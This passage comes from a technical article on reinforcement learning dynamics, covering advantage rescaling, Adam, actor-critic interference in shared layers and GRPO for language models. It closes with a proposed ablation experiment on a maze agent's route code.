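| 0.9 | 2.20 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 10,017 | 200 |

Rescaling cuts the time needed to go from 0.99 to 0.999 from 905 units to 43. It therefore speeds up the kind of learning that barely changes the return.

Normalizing advantages also amplifies noise. If every action in a batch was good, the advantages differ only because the critic's predictions are slightly off. Normalization scales differences of around 0.001 up to around 1, and subtracting the mean gives about half the good actions a negative advantage. The damage is greatest where the policy doesn't yet strongly favor one action. Per unit of advantage, an action with a probability of 0.999 contributes only 0.001 to the gradient with respect to its logit z, compared with 0.5 for an action with a probability of 0.5.

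Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested rescaling in an agent close to its maximum reward. They used a variant of PPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, with and without rescaling. The two runs had similar training reward, but their networks developed differently. The advantages grew as the policy approached the optimum with rescaling, but stayed small without it. The rescaled run also did worse on a separate maths competition, a sign of overfitting. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems the effect was weaker, which Qi and colleagues attribute to training not having fully converged.

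One remedy is to set a minimum for the divisor. The control method in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) does this because the spread of returns approaches zero as the policy converges.

Adam also rescales updates, dividing them by the typical size of recent gradients, so a steady gradient produces steps of about the same size whether it is large or small. ICLR Blog Track reports that the official PPO code adds 0.00001 to the divisor, so this holds until gradients become about that small. With a steady gradient of 0.01, the step is 99.9% of the learning rate, and with one of 0.001, it is 99%. If Adam adjusted z directly in the two-action example, z would grow at a nearly constant speed. Going from p = 0.99 to 0.999 would then take half as long as reaching 0.99, whereas with plain gradient ascent it would take more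 than eight times as long as reaching 0.99.

Real gradients are noisy, and noise reduces the average step Adam takes in response to a steady gradient. Suppose the policy term gives a weight in the shared layer a steady gradient of 0.001, while the critic term adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adam divides by the root mean square of recent gradients, which is about 0.01 here, so the average step is only a tenth of the learning rate. The critic can therefore slow the policy's effect on the shared layer even when the critic's own gradient averages to zero.

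Adam removes the overall scale of the loss, so multiplying every term by ten would change almost nothing. Rescaling the advantages still matters because it enlarges only the policy term. If the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05, rescaling turns a difference of 0.01 between two actions into 0.2. The entropy bonus then balances that difference at z = 20 instead of z = 1, and the agent almost always picks the better action. Rescaling also gives the policy term more weight relative to the critic's loss in the layers they share.

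### What the actor and critic each put into a layer

Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate networks and found that the two main terms shape a layer very differently. Besides the information about levels and actions, they measured how well a layer's activity distinguished pairs of consecutive moments from unrelated pairs. Compared with the shared layers, the actor's own layers scored 96% lower on this last measure, and the critic's own layers scored 324% higher.

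An imaginary agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line illustrates the contrast between actor and critic. The actor's simplest sufficient code has two states, one for each correct action. The critic's needs many more, because the expected return depends on how many parts are left. An optimal policy can't work from the critic's most compact code alone, since that code doesn't record whether the current part is defective.

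The maze creates a similar conflict. A step forward may be the best action both 15 and 17 steps from the target, so the actor can respond the same way in both situations, but the critic has to predict 0.86 in one and 0.84 in the other. The value of a spot also depends on which route the agent is heading for. This makes the critic a plausible source of the route code, though the actor also needs some memory of the shortcut because it can't always see whether the gap is open.

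The policy and critic gradients both change a shared layer, and their relative strength determines the compromise between them. If the policy gradient shrinks faster than the critic's, the layer may slowly shift towards what the critic needs, with little change in the return. Garcin and colleagues measured their agents only at the end of training, so their results don't show whether this shift happens. The complexity of the gridworld agent's solution fell without a critic, so not every kind of late change requires one.

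The critic still has some influence on the actor when their networks are separate. Information about value rose by 41% in the critic's separate layers and by 37% in the actor's, although no critic gradient reached the actor's layers. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting this information, or the critic might have influenced the policy, through the advantages, so that the agent encountered observations containing more of it. The actor's layers captured almost the same share of the available value information in both designs (89.3% with shared layers and 90.1% with separate ones), which supports the second explanation. A route code could likewise grow in an actor with its own layers because the critic has changed where the agent goes. Only a test on fixed paths would rule this out.

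### Language models and groups of answers

Many language models learn from rewards without a critic. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and answer i gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If seven of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the other earns 0, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the reward term vanishes for that prompt. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time gets no reward gradient from 92% of its groups, and one that answers correctly 99.9% of the time gets none from 99% of them.

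The maze agent has no such exact cut-off, because small errors in its critic's predictions produce non-zero advantages even when every episode goes equally well. Where the cut-off does exist, it applies to each prompt separately. Updates from harder prompts change the same weights, so the activity on a solved prompt can still shift. Any other terms in the loss, such as an entropy bonus, still apply too.

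Nearly equal rewards cause more trouble than identical ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.701 and 0.702 advantages of −1 and 1, the same as rewards of 0 and 1 would get. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Part I* (2025), a study of training choices for reasoning models, found that leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated, but made little difference when they varied more. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds that the rescaling hurts when rewards are noisy and close together, but has little effect when they are sparse and free of noise. The maze's reward has no noise, so the noise there would have to come from the critic and the agent's random choice of actions.

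These results concern rewards, gradients and answer quality, and provide little evidence about internal features. The probe scores from the language models that learned a board game do measure features, but they compare only the start and end of training, so they don't show how features change during a plateau.

### What each cause predicts for the route code

Changing the training at the plateau should have different effects depending on what causes the route code's late growth.

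| Possible cause | Change to the training | Expected effect on the route code |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is still becoming more certain | Remove the policy term | Growth stops. With the term in place, the code grows in step with the logit gaps where the routes divide |
| The critic is still improving | Keep the critic's gradient out of the shared layers | Growth stops. With the gradient in place, the routes separate mainly along directions that predict value |
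| The entropy bonus is shifting near-equal choices | Remove the bonus | Growth stops, or speeds up if the bonus was holding the policy back |
| Rescaling enlarges small advantages | Use raw advantages | Growth slows sharply |
| Noisy gradients move the network to flatter solutions | Use much larger batches | Growth slows, although the average gradient is the same |
| Adam keeps the steps large | Use plain gradient descent, matched to Adam's speed at the checkpoint | Growth starts at the same speed but gradually slows |

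Some of these causes can work together. Using raw advantages reduces both the useful part of the policy gradient and its noise, so if growth slowed, we couldn't tell which of the two mattered. Larger batches mainly reduce the noise. If the code grows more slowly with raw advantages but not with larger batches, the enlarged policy gradient is the better explanation.

### Switching off one term at a time

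The experiment would start from agents trained at p = 0.8, each at the point where its own shortcut use has stopped rising.

1. Restore the agent's weights, its learning rate and Adam's running averages.
2. Make several copies. Leave one unchanged as a control and make one change from the table in each of the others.
3. Train every copy for another four million steps, repeating each version with different random numbers.
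4. Save checkpoints along the way, replay the same recorded paths through all of them with the shortcut open, and calculate the route score.

Separately recording the average distance between the routes and the largest distance in the layer would also help, because the score can rise when only the largest distance falls.

A good way to remove the critic's term is to block its gradient before it reaches the shared layers, while letting the critic's own branch keep learning. Stopping the whole critic from learning works less well, because its outdated predictions make the advantages less accurate, which also changes the policy term. Phasic Policy Gradient, one of the algorithms in Garcin and colleagues' study, already blocks the critic's gradient this way for part of its training.

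Removing the policy term causes the opposite problem. The critic keeps changing the shared layer, which shifts the action probabilities, and nothing corrects them. The agent may then behave differently and so train on different experience. Using a frozen copy of the plateau agent to collect all the data could avoid this. The critic would then learn the values of a fixed policy, and any growth in the route code could come only from the critic and the entropy bonus, or from the critic alone if the bonus were also removed.

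Adam could also produce a misleading result. In the example with a steady policy gradient of 0.001 and critic noise of 0.01, blocking the critic's gradient would make the policy's steps about ten times as large. The route code might then grow faster, which would make it look as if the critic had been slowing its growth. Researchers could prevent this by still calculating Adam's divisor from the full loss while applying only the chosen terms to the weights.

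If the code kept growing no matter which single term was removed, several terms might each be enough to cause the growth, or noise from any of them might move the network. Running each term alone, with both normal and larger batches, would help distinguish these explanations.

Comparing the gradients of the separate terms at a frozen checkpoint would take less compute, but it can't replace this experiment, because a gradient describes only the next small step and the route code grew over millions of steps. In the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk found that some additional tasks clearly improved the final policies even though those tasks' gradients were almost at right angles to the navigation gradient.

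Liu and Borisyuk did not run a switch-off experiment on the shortcut agents, but others have done parts of it. Qi and colleagues switched off the rescaling of advantages and followed training to nearly full reward. They tracked rewards and test scores but did not track a code inside the network. Garcin and colleagues measured what the layers encoded, but in networks whose actor and critic were separate from the start of training. Combining the two approaches in the maze would take fairly little computation, since the networks have only 64 units per layer and the recorded paths already exist.
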